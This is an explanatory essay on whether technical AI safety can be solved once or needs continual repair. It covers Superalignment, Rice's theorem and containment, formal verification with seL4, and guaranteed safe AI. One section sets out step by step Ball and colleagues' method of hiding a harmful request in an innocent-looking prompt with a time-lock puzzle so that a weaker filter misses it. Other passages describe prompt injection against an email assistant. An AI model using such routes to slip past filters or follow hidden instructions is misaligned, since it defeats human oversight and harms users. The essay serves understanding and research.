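# Whether technical AI safety can be solved once or needs continual testing and repair

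## What it would mean to solve AI safety

Technical AI safety is the work of making AI systems safe by designing, training, testing and containing them, rather than by writing laws and policy about them. Much of it concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about whether this work can ever end, partly because they have different views about AI and partly because they mean different things by "solved". Some think the problem has a solution that someone has to find before anyone builds the most capable systems. Others think safety is an engineering practice that will last as long as people build and use new systems.

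Technical work has limits whether AI safety can be solved once or needs continual testing and repair. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay by a Harvard faculty member, uses "AI safety" to mean only the technical means of preventing large-scale harm from deployed AI. This definition excludes a government's use of AI for mass surveillance, because technical means alone can't stop it.

Most of the systems at issue are language models, which developers make in stages. First, a training program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue any text, whether helpful or vile, so the developer trains it further. This often involves reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the training pushes the model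 towards the kind they preferred. Because programmers don't write the model's behaviour directly, developers have to test the model to find out how it behaves. They also do red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems deliberately try to make the model fail before others do. Many developers then practise iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using the failures they see to improve the safeguards and later systems.

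### Four senses of "solved"

The most demanding sense of solving AI safety is a guarantee, meaning a proof that a given system will never do a stated harmful thing. For an AI system that sets the dose on an insulin pump, a guarantee would be a mathematical proof that the pump never delivers more than a fixed amount in an hour, whatever the sensors report. The proof must cover the system that patients actually wear, and the harm must be stated exactly. Even very high reliability is not a guarantee. Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, but nobody has proved that an airliner can't crash. The same essay calls for AI systems that comply with a specification (an exact statement of what a system must or must not do) as reliably as the stakes require, but says that nobody yet knows how to build them.

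A general method is a way of making systems safe that works on later models without new research. Suppose a laboratory finds a training procedure that stops its current model from lying to users. It applies the same procedure to the next three models, each far more capable than the last, and outside testers find that it works every time. That would be good evidence that the method is general, while success on a single model would not be. A general method does not have to come with a proof that it never fails, so the models might still lie once in a billion answers.

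Designers can also close a class of failures, which means building the system so that failures of that kind can't happen, instead of finding and fixing them case by case. In an SQL injection attack on ordinary software, someone types database commands into a web form and the site's database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the user's input separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as a command. This works better than trying to list every dangerous string of characters. The AI counterpart is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing an order to forward the user's bank statements. That class would be closed if the assistant's design kept text in an incoming message from ever triggering an action the user hadn't asked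 for, whatever the wording, but not if a filter only caught 99% of the known wordings.

The last sense is a handover, in which people make one AI system trustworthy enough to do the remaining safety work. They would then have to get only the first such system right. This could be an AI researcher, about as good as a human expert, that works out how to train its successors safely. The handover would be achieved once people had good grounds to rely on its research without redoing it, including its reports that something can't be done safely. An AI system that writes code for a safety team doesn't meet that standard if the team has to check every result.

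A laboratory could achieve any one of these without the other three. The proof about the insulin pump does not help make next year's chatbot safe, and an assistant immune to prompt injection may still lie.

### Two senses of "ongoing"

"Ongoing" work can also mean either routine upkeep of a known method or new research for each generation of the threat. Doctors have to keep vaccinating each year's children against measles, but nobody has to invent the vaccine again. Bacteria, however, evolve resistance to antibiotics, so researchers have to keep finding new drugs to keep infections treatable.

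Upkeep and new research could both go on forever, but if safety needs only upkeep, a developer with enough staff and patience can keep its models safe. If every generation of models needs new research, safety depends on researchers making discoveries in time, even though they can't schedule them.

Upkeep also takes significant work. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives the example of MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file so that a computer can detect changes to it. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020. Better algorithms existed for most of that time, so the remaining work was the dull task of getting people to switch.

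Two engineers at a laboratory could agree on every fact about its safety training and still disagree about whether it has solved the problem. The same method might have worked, unchanged, on four generations of models, while sixty people still spend three months before each release applying it, running tests and patching what they find. One engineer would say the problem is solved because the method keeps working, and the other would say it isn't because the work has to be repeated for every release. Further experiments wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the first engineer takes "solved" to mean having a general method and the second takes it to mean that no more work is needed.

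These senses make some of the public positions easier to place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that a failure with a sufficiently capable system would kill everyone, so the solution has to come before such a system is built. In 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, bet on a handover. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, denies that safety is a problem with a final solution. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, treats it as unending work for institutions.

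### The Superalignment project

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a new team with the goal of solving within four years the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far.

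The hurry came from a weakness in training on human feedback, which depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Sutskever and Leike expected that people would not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it "to solve the rest of the problem", in the words of the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

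To trust that first automated researcher, the team needed a training method that would still work on tasks too hard for people to judge, with AI systems helping to evaluate other AI systems. It also needed automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious workings inside the model. It planned to test all of this by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its tools caught them. The handover therefore depended on something close to a general method, but the plan as a whole was less final than its deadline suggested, since OpenAI wrote of aligning superintelligence "iteratively".

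According to a footnote to the announcement, the team would count the problem as solved only if its evidence also won over other researchers in machine learning and AI safety. This makes success partly a matter of persuasion, and a whole community can be wrong, but people who don't expect a proof have few other standards to use.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, then reported, citing half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had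 ever settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned. One said the shortage had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

This is poor evidence that nobody can solve alignment to a deadline. The team had less than a quarter of its planned four years and, if the sources are right, a small fraction of its promised computing power. It published some research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but it didn't get far enough to fail at its main task.

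The episode changed what OpenAI's leaders said they were aiming for. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". As Kahn noted, this put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future models safe. In his account, the shift followed resignations and a fight over chips rather than any discovery about alignment.

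*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* offers two objections to the handover plan itself, which don't depend on how OpenAI treated the team. The first is that by the time anyone has a superhuman safety researcher, AI agents will already be working throughout the economy in places where they can do great harm, because AI abilities grow unevenly and many companies in many countries develop and deploy them at once. The second is that safety will take defence in depth, rather than a single brilliant idea that an AI scientist could find. Defence in depth means several layers of protection arranged so that harm requires all of them to fail, and developers have to build much of this beforehand. An AI scientist would also browse the web and import other people's software, which gives attackers a way in. The essay instead proposes spending a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power on safety at all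 times.

The timing objection is serious for any plan that postpones safety work until the AI researcher arrives. It is weaker against the plan OpenAI announced, because the new team was to work alongside the teams already making current models safer. The second objection rests on a forecast that there is no deep insight to find, and the essay supports that forecast with little more than an analogy to computer security.

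### Solving, handling and avoiding

In his 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to define "solve", starting with two goals, safety and benefits. Safety, in his restricted sense, means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do. Pursuing the benefits can lead to a loss of control.

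Carlsmith counts losing control of superintelligent AI agents as failure and distinguishes three other outcomes. People avoid the alignment problem if they never build such agents, and he says the world was avoiding it in this sense when he wrote. They handle the problem if they build the agents and keep control of them but can't safely use their main abilities, perhaps using them only for mathematics or under extreme restrictions. They solve it if they build the agents, keep control of them and can safely use their main abilities.

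The debate over whether AI safety can be solved once or needs continual repair assumes that someone will build superintelligent agents. The option of not building them therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. Carlsmith suggests that narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds might supply most of the same benefits, at some cost in time and money. But this option also needs continual upkeep, because everyone has to keep refraining from building superintelligent agents, and he doubts that this will last.

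Carlsmith's standard for "solved" is deliberately modest. A solution would provide safe, superintelligent AI that could help with the next generation of systems, or warn that no safe next step exists. It doesn't require that anyone can safely build still more powerful systems, compete with reckless rivals, or permanently rule out a loss of control. One company could solve alignment in his sense while a rival's rogue system was already loose. He admits that it sounds odd to say you solved a problem and then failed on it later, but he accepts this because he thinks that demanding permanent safety is an attempt to control the future too tightly. Relying on AI help in this way is close to handing over safety research, though Carlsmith wants people to keep trying to understand their situation and to steer, and he is wary of transferring decisions wholesale to machines.

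### The wicked-problem argument

Others think "solve" is the wrong word. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay from about May 2025, argues this for two reasons. The first is that there is no single "we" for an AI system to be aligned with, because individual users, shareholders, majorities and developers want different things, and there is no agreed account of objective morality to use instead. The second is that what alignment requires keeps changing as people, AI systems and the world change. The essay compares alignment to raising children, staying married, keeping allies and running an economy, and treats it as something people have to maintain.

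Much of the disagreement between this essay and Carlsmith's is over wording. Both expect safety work to continue after any early success. Carlsmith calls that early success a solution, while the other essay says that calling it one misleads people. Their substantive disagreement is about whether anyone can say what safety is without first settling whose values count. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, at least for the worst outcomes, because a loss of control would typically be so flagrant that nearly everyone involved, whatever their politics, would see that something was going horribly wrong.

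The idea behind the category-mistake argument dates from 1973, when Rittel and Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that problems of social policy, which they called "wicked", have no definitive and objective answers. In a pluralistic society no one can point to an undisputed public good, so a policy can't be correct or false in the way that a sum can.

Hendrycks brought the term "wicked problem" to AI in his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, where he sorts challenges into puzzles, problems and wicked problems. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, from the online edition (AI Safety Book), gives an example of each. A school timetable is a puzzle because all the information is available and logical steps lead to an answer. A refrigerator that won't cool is a problem. Someone has to investigate the cause, but it will be clear when the refrigerator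 is fixed. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem because it has many causes, no remedy is simply right, and remedies have unintended effects. When one university campus banned single-use water bottles, people who had forgotten their reusable ones bought more sugary drinks. *Conclusion*, the online edition's summary, also classes AI safety as a wicked problem and says no one can solve it "once and for all".

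His reason is that AI systems and the societies that use them are complex. Their behaviour comes from interactions among many parts, so nobody can work it out by studying the parts one at a time. He argues in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* that analysis alone therefore won't find every hazard, just as it won't find every side effect of a drug, which is why medicine has clinical trials. A safe system may also stop being safe when developers scale it up. Larger language models have gained abilities that no one trained them for, such as three-digit arithmetic, and the ability to deceive might emerge in the same way. He recommends making small systems safe and enlarging them cautiously, but says this doesn't guarantee safety.

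Rittel and Webber's argument is about values, and it covers less of technical AI safety than it seems to. It applies to questions people disagree about, such as what a chatbot should say about abortion. But a problem isn't "wicked" in their 1973 sense when everyone agrees on what the failure is, however hard that failure may be to prevent. For example, people agree that an email assistant shouldn't send a user's bank statements to a stranger.

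The argument from complexity is better, and it counts most against a general method. If new behaviour can appear with scale, four successes in a row don't show that the fifth model will be safe. But it supports "not yet" more firmly than "never". Hendrycks himself says that complexity can lie in our understanding rather than in the thing. Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in very cold materials, once looked like an irreducible tangle of interacting electrons. Then physicists found that they could explain it by treating pairs of electrons as the basic unit, and it became comparatively simple. Someone may one day find the right unit for neural networks. (A defender of the wicked-problem view could fairly answer that electrons don't look for ways round a theory, whereas the people who attack AI systems do.)

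It may be possible to solve some parts of AI safety permanently, even if the whole problem is open-ended. People don't expect medicine to eliminate all disease, but the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Efforts to eradicate malaria have not yet succeeded. Smallpox had no animal host, and one vaccine worked everywhere, whereas mosquitoes carry malaria and its parasite evolves resistance to drugs. Calling disease a wicked problem would not have helped anyone in 1950 predict which of the two would be eradicated. Similarly, people have to examine lying, prompt injection and other AI failures individually to find out whether each has features that make a permanent solution possible.

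## What can and cannot be proved about an AI system

A guarantee would need less upkeep than any other kind of solution. A correct proof about a fixed program stays correct, so nobody has to keep testing for the failure it excludes. Some computer scientists think a theorem from the 1950s makes guarantees impossible for very capable AI. Engineers have proved strong claims about working software, and some researchers hope to extend their methods to AI.

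### Rice's theorem

The case for impossibility starts from the halting problem, the task of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for many programs, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do it correctly for all of them. If a perfect halting checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave, so a perfect checker can't exist.

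In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers semantic properties, which depend on a program's behaviour (such as whether it ever prints the letter X) and not on how the code is written. Any semantic property that is non-trivial (some programs have it and others don't) is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

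The proof shows that a checker for any such property could also be used to check whether programs halt. Call the property P, and suppose that a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks it. (If that program has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Since P is non-trivial, some program A has it. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like A. The new program has P if T stops, and lacks P if T runs forever, because it then never reaches A. A checker for P would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible.

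In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm checker that can decide whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. They then describe a program that runs another program on a given input in isolation and, once that finishes, carries out an explicitly harmful routine. It does harm exactly when the other program halts, so the harm checker would again solve the halting problem.

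This shows only that nobody can build a harm checker that works for all programs. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine useful against epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be restricted in this way. They conclude that a harm checker could at best have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

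### One program at a time

Popular summaries of this paper claimed more than the theorem does. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) pointed out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) explains that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular program, especially one written with the proof in mind.

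The remaining dispute is about the assumption that a superintelligent machine would run arbitrary programs. CSER answers that designers could build an AI system that doesn't. A person with paper and pencil can also carry out any program by hand, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to work on for reasons. This answer is good for a reasoning machine but weaker for today's AI agents, because running code that strangers wrote is a large part of what they are used for.

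There are two better answers. The first is that a checker can make all its mistakes on the safe side. The definition that Alfonseca and colleagues use requires the control strategy to allow every harmless program, and Rice's theorem rules that out. But a cautious checker could approve a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless, and block everything else. It would block many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. Many programming languages already have checkers like this, which reject some programs that would have run correctly. The second answer is to prove something about the system that runs the program instead of the program itself. If an operating system provably stops programs from writing outside their own area of memory, nobody needs to predict what a program will try to write.

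Neither answer makes advanced AI safe. A cautious checker might block so much that nobody would use it, and a container doesn't control what people do with the system's output. CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle but so complicated that it still surprises everyone in practice. But these are engineering difficulties, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle how bad they are. The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, and a guarantee about a particular system doesn't require one.

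### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties rather than try to check an arbitrary system afterwards. They start with the fact that an ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, on each input. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, so someone could in principle run the network on all of them and use a "judge", a program that approves or rejects each output, to see whether any output is unacceptable. In their words, alignment is then "decidable, though intractable".

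Even if a program always halts, its safety may be undecidable when there is no limit on the length of its input. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs some other program T for n steps, and prints something forbidden only if T has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs only if T never stops, so a general method for deciding whether such programs are safe would also solve the halting problem. Real language models have a maximum input length, which removes this difficulty, but the number of possible inputs is still a problem.

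If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in its input can hold any of those tokens. An input of 1,000 tokens, about two pages of text, can therefore take 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, different forms. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom were a computer that had checked a billion billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about 4 × 10^115 inputs by now, or around one in every 10^4884. Current models accept inputs much longer than 1,000 tokens.

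Nobody will ever establish that a language model is safe by checking every input. A proof may still be possible, because proofs rarely go through cases one at a time. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, covers infinitely many right-angled triangles. But a proof needs some regularity to reason from, and it is hard to find one among billions of numbers adjusted by a training program. Melo and colleagues suggest using the regions of input within which a network behaves linearly, so that one calculation covers a whole region, but a large network has an enormous number of these regions too.

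They also propose running the judge every time the network produces an output. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a dummy output that the judge accepts, such as a refusal. This guarantees that the combined system satisfies the judge on every input, and nobody has to analyse the network. The guarantee is easy to get when the judge is easy to write. In their example, a network reports how confident it is that a picture shows a cat, and the judge only has to check that the number is between 0 and 1. They admit that in practice the main difficulty is defining the judge. For example, nobody knows how to write a judge that rejects all harmful medical advice and nothing else.

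In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that a developer can build an agent by running a model in a loop, feeding its outputs back as inputs until a task is done. Each step still halts, but the loop may not, and a judge defined for single outputs may approve every step of a harmful plan. A counter that shuts the agent down after a fixed number of steps ensures that the loop halts. They say this makes alignment decidable in principle but doesn't make the agent aligned.

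### Filters weaker than the model

Developers already use filters as rough versions of the judge. These programs block harmful requests to a language model or harmful answers from it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved a theorem about filters that block requests.

They assume that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. Otherwise, they argue, a developer might as well use the filter in place of the model, and would then have to wonder whether the filter itself was aligned. The filter's designers can try out prompts on the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internals when in use. The filter must also let through nearly all of a varied supply of innocent prompts, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. Finally, they make the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles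 exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve. A toy version uses the number 77. The solver starts from 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times means raising 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024, and a theorem of Euler's lets her replace that power by its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a vast number of squarings, the shortcut is still quick. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help.

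The attack uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its answer as a key to encrypt the request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together make a string of digits that looks random.
2. Language models use random numbers to choose each word. The attacker has an ordinary model write an innocent prompt, perhaps a question about growing tomatoes, but supplies the string in place of the random numbers.
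3. The target model works backwards from the words to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The filter receives what reads as a question about tomatoes. It can't distinguish this prompt from a real question without solving the time-lock puzzle, and it doesn't run long enough to do that. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied supply of innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a model for which this attack works. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key that the attacker can use, the attack also defeats much stronger filters and doesn't need the puzzle.

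The theorem is about a model built to decode hidden messages. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw previously regarded as a theoretical edge case. The theft is a reason to take odd results seriously, but it doesn't show that a normally trained model would decode time-locked requests. The theorem is most worrying for a company that runs a model somebody else made, since the maker could have added the decoder deliberately.

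The proof by Ball and colleagues therefore counts against a general method that relies only on external filters with less computing power than the model, because no such filter protects every possible model. The proof doesn't settle whether a filter can work well on a particular model, and it doesn't apply to filters that read the model's internal workings or have as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't achieve safety, but they have proved only that there are models that external filters with less computing power can't make safe.

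Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about filters on a model's answers, and it holds even for filters that run longer than the model. Here the harm is hidden in the answer and appears only when someone acts on it. In the proof, the rule for what counts as harmful is constructed along with the model, so the result is further from practice, but the situation is familiar. They mention a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the firm away from certain kinds of client, and a reader might approve every paragraph of such a plan.

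Ball and colleagues use both results against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard AI agents with a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but never act. If the guard is weaker than the agent, attackers can hide requests from it. If it is just as capable and also trustworthy, Ball and colleagues see no reason to use the untrusted agent at all. But people may want the agent for work that a system designed never to act can't do.

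### A kernel with a proof

Some large programs outside AI have been proved correct, and the best known is the kernel seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C always behave as its specification requires. They believed this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

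The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract specifies what the kernel does when a program makes a request, but not how. The second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code itself. The team proved that each description behaves in accordance with the more abstract one before it, so whatever they proved about the abstract specification in the same logic also holds for the code. People had to devise the proofs, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. Around 80% of the properties they proved were about invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that every link in a list points to the right place. Invariants take a lot of work to prove because any part of the kernel might break one by accident.

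The project has since extended the proofs. On some processors they now cover the machine code that runs, and they show that one application can't change another's data or learn from it without authorisation. They also rule out whole classes of common programming errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Attackers have exploited buffer overflows for decades, but nobody needs to look for them in the verified parts of seL4.

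The seL4 kernel's record since 2009 is good evidence that formal verification works. Its developers report that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own account, but it compares code from the same team in the same product.

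Each of these proofs rests on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists code that is assumed to be correct, including about 340 lines of assembly for one type of processor and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware must also work as modeled, so no proof holds if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or work correctly, because they could overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing, so the time one program takes might still reveal something to another.

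The developers also run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Some cover the unverified parts, and others check the specification, because the code can match the specification exactly and still not do what its designers wanted. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick warns users that having a verified kernel doesn't mean having no bugs, and that downloading seL4 doesn't give them a verified system. They have to find out which proofs hold for their configuration and set it up correctly.

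The most direct use of such a kernel for AI is as a container. Suppose a company runs an AI agent in one compartment of an seL4 machine and its payment records in another, and gives the agent no permission to write to the records. If the assumptions hold, the agent can't alter them, however clever it is and whatever instructions someone has hidden in its email. Some defences against prompt injection work on the same principle. But the proof covers only what the agent can write to. The agent might still persuade an employee with access to the records to change them.

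The verification also took a lot of work. According to the blogger Justin Lin's notes on the 2009 paper, it required about 11 person-years and some 200,000 lines of proof, while writing the C code took 2.2 person-years. There were roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of C, even though the designers had kept the program small and simple so that they could prove things about it.

### Where verified systems fail

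Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three distributed systems that already had proofs of correctness. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network and have to stay consistent even if some of them crash. The researchers reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, many of them serious enough to crash servers or produce wrong results.

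None of these bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Fonseca and colleagues reported that they had searched for more than eight months and had looked specifically for protocol bugs (quoted in Faria's 2017 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). The bugs were in the specification, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Fonseca and colleagues knew of protocol bugs in comparable systems without proofs, so the proofs had worked for the part they covered.

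Bugs in the specification matter most for AI. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes on the study, observes that a specification can promise too little or too much, and gives the example of whether a system carries out each request at most once. Suppose a customer sends a payment, the bank's reply gets lost, and the customer's computer sends the payment again. If the specification doesn't rule out paying twice, a system can pay twice and still satisfy it. A test with a lost reply might catch this, but more proof against the same specification wouldn't.

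In reply to Faria, Jones (2017) objected in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that comparing verified systems with unverified ones is too easy. The useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same money, and the study doesn't answer it. Chip designers have settled on proving the correctness of small parts, such as the circuit that divides numbers, and running random tests on larger designs.

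### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to provide safety guarantees for AI systems. They note that societies demand high safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that some AI systems will soon be at least as critical. They argue that above some threshold of risk, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

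Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate could give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The certificate is a stricter requirement because a computer could check it.

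Proving that an insulin pump never delivers more than a fixed amount in an hour requires only a model of the pump. Proving that it never lets the patient's blood sugar fall dangerously low also requires a world model that covers how fast her body absorbs insulin, what she eats and whether she goes running. A verifier might show that the chance of a dangerous fall in any year is below one in a million, but if the world model leaves out the effects of a fever, that figure doesn't apply on days when she has one.

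Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, thinks this problem is close to fatal because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could derive theorems. Even with the rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is hard to get. Dickson adds that engineers who build real-world software have understood these limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of verification for AI mostly dismiss them.

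*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar objection with examples from biology. The speaker estimated that some of the proposals would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, when nobody knows what a large share of human RNA does. He liked the idea of using AI to write verified software, but didn't think it could replace other work on AI safety. One of his reasons was that building only verified tools would mean giving up generally capable AI, which those tools couldn't compete with.

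Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points and drew different conclusions. He accepted that the slow spread of formal methods is some evidence of big obstacles. But he expects that over the next decade people will face much more powerful adversaries, which would make strong guarantees more valuable, and that AI systems will become much better at mathematics, which would make guarantees easier to produce.

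Another reply is to replace the neural network with code that can be verified. *Provably Safe AI*, also a FAR.AI talk, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and wrote Python code that did the same thing. The researchers then translated the code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. A user can then run the code instead of the network. The speaker called this a toy example. It works because addition has a short exact procedure, and there may be no such procedure for much of what people use language models for, such as judging whether a letter sounds rude.

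The objections and the replies are mostly about different tasks. Dickson's argument is strong for a general assistant that talks to millions of strangers, since the world model would have to include the strangers. It is much weaker for software that acts only inside a computer, where engineers designed the "world" and know its rules. Physical systems with a narrow job, such as the pump or a power grid, fall in between, and scientists already have useful models of many of them. The prospects for guaranteed safe AI therefore depend on how much of the work people want from AI can be done in settings they can model well.

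### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas in Britain is a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body. An early description in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme set out in part to build a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates. It also funded six teams, with backgrounds from economics to practical philosophy, to study how specifications could reflect what society values.

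A second part was to develop the machine learning that would use this platform. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a listing of the funding call from June 2025, shows £18 million for a single team to lead the next phase of this work. ARIA stopped that competition shortly before applications closed. In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it would probably have picked no winner, because the value of a dedicated team had fallen. The programme's leaders now expected many of the capabilities they had planned to fund to "come online soon by default", based on the trend across the last four or five leading models.

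Dalrymple led the programme until then, and Nora Ammann is now its director. Its thesis changed in May 2026, and ARIA now concentrates on the tools and their use in cybersecurity. It is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA still lists power grids and clinical trial design as possible demonstrations.

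ARIA cancelled the competition because it expected commercial laboratories to supply the machine learning anyway, not because the approach had failed. But the new focus moves the programme towards software and hardware, where seL4 had already shown that proofs can work, and away from the messy physical settings that Dickson thinks nobody can model well enough.

### When AI writes the proofs

Omohundro's prediction that AI would get better at mathematics has come true quickly. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). OpenAI tried all ten and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A proof in ordinary prose can look convincing but contain a gap that only a handful of people may be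 able to spot.

Six months later OpenAI had a way around this. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of its Astra model on ten problems that had been open for a decade or more. Each result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean programmers write "sorry" where they have left a step unproved, and Quartz (2026) reported that "sorry" appeared in none of the ten proofs. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

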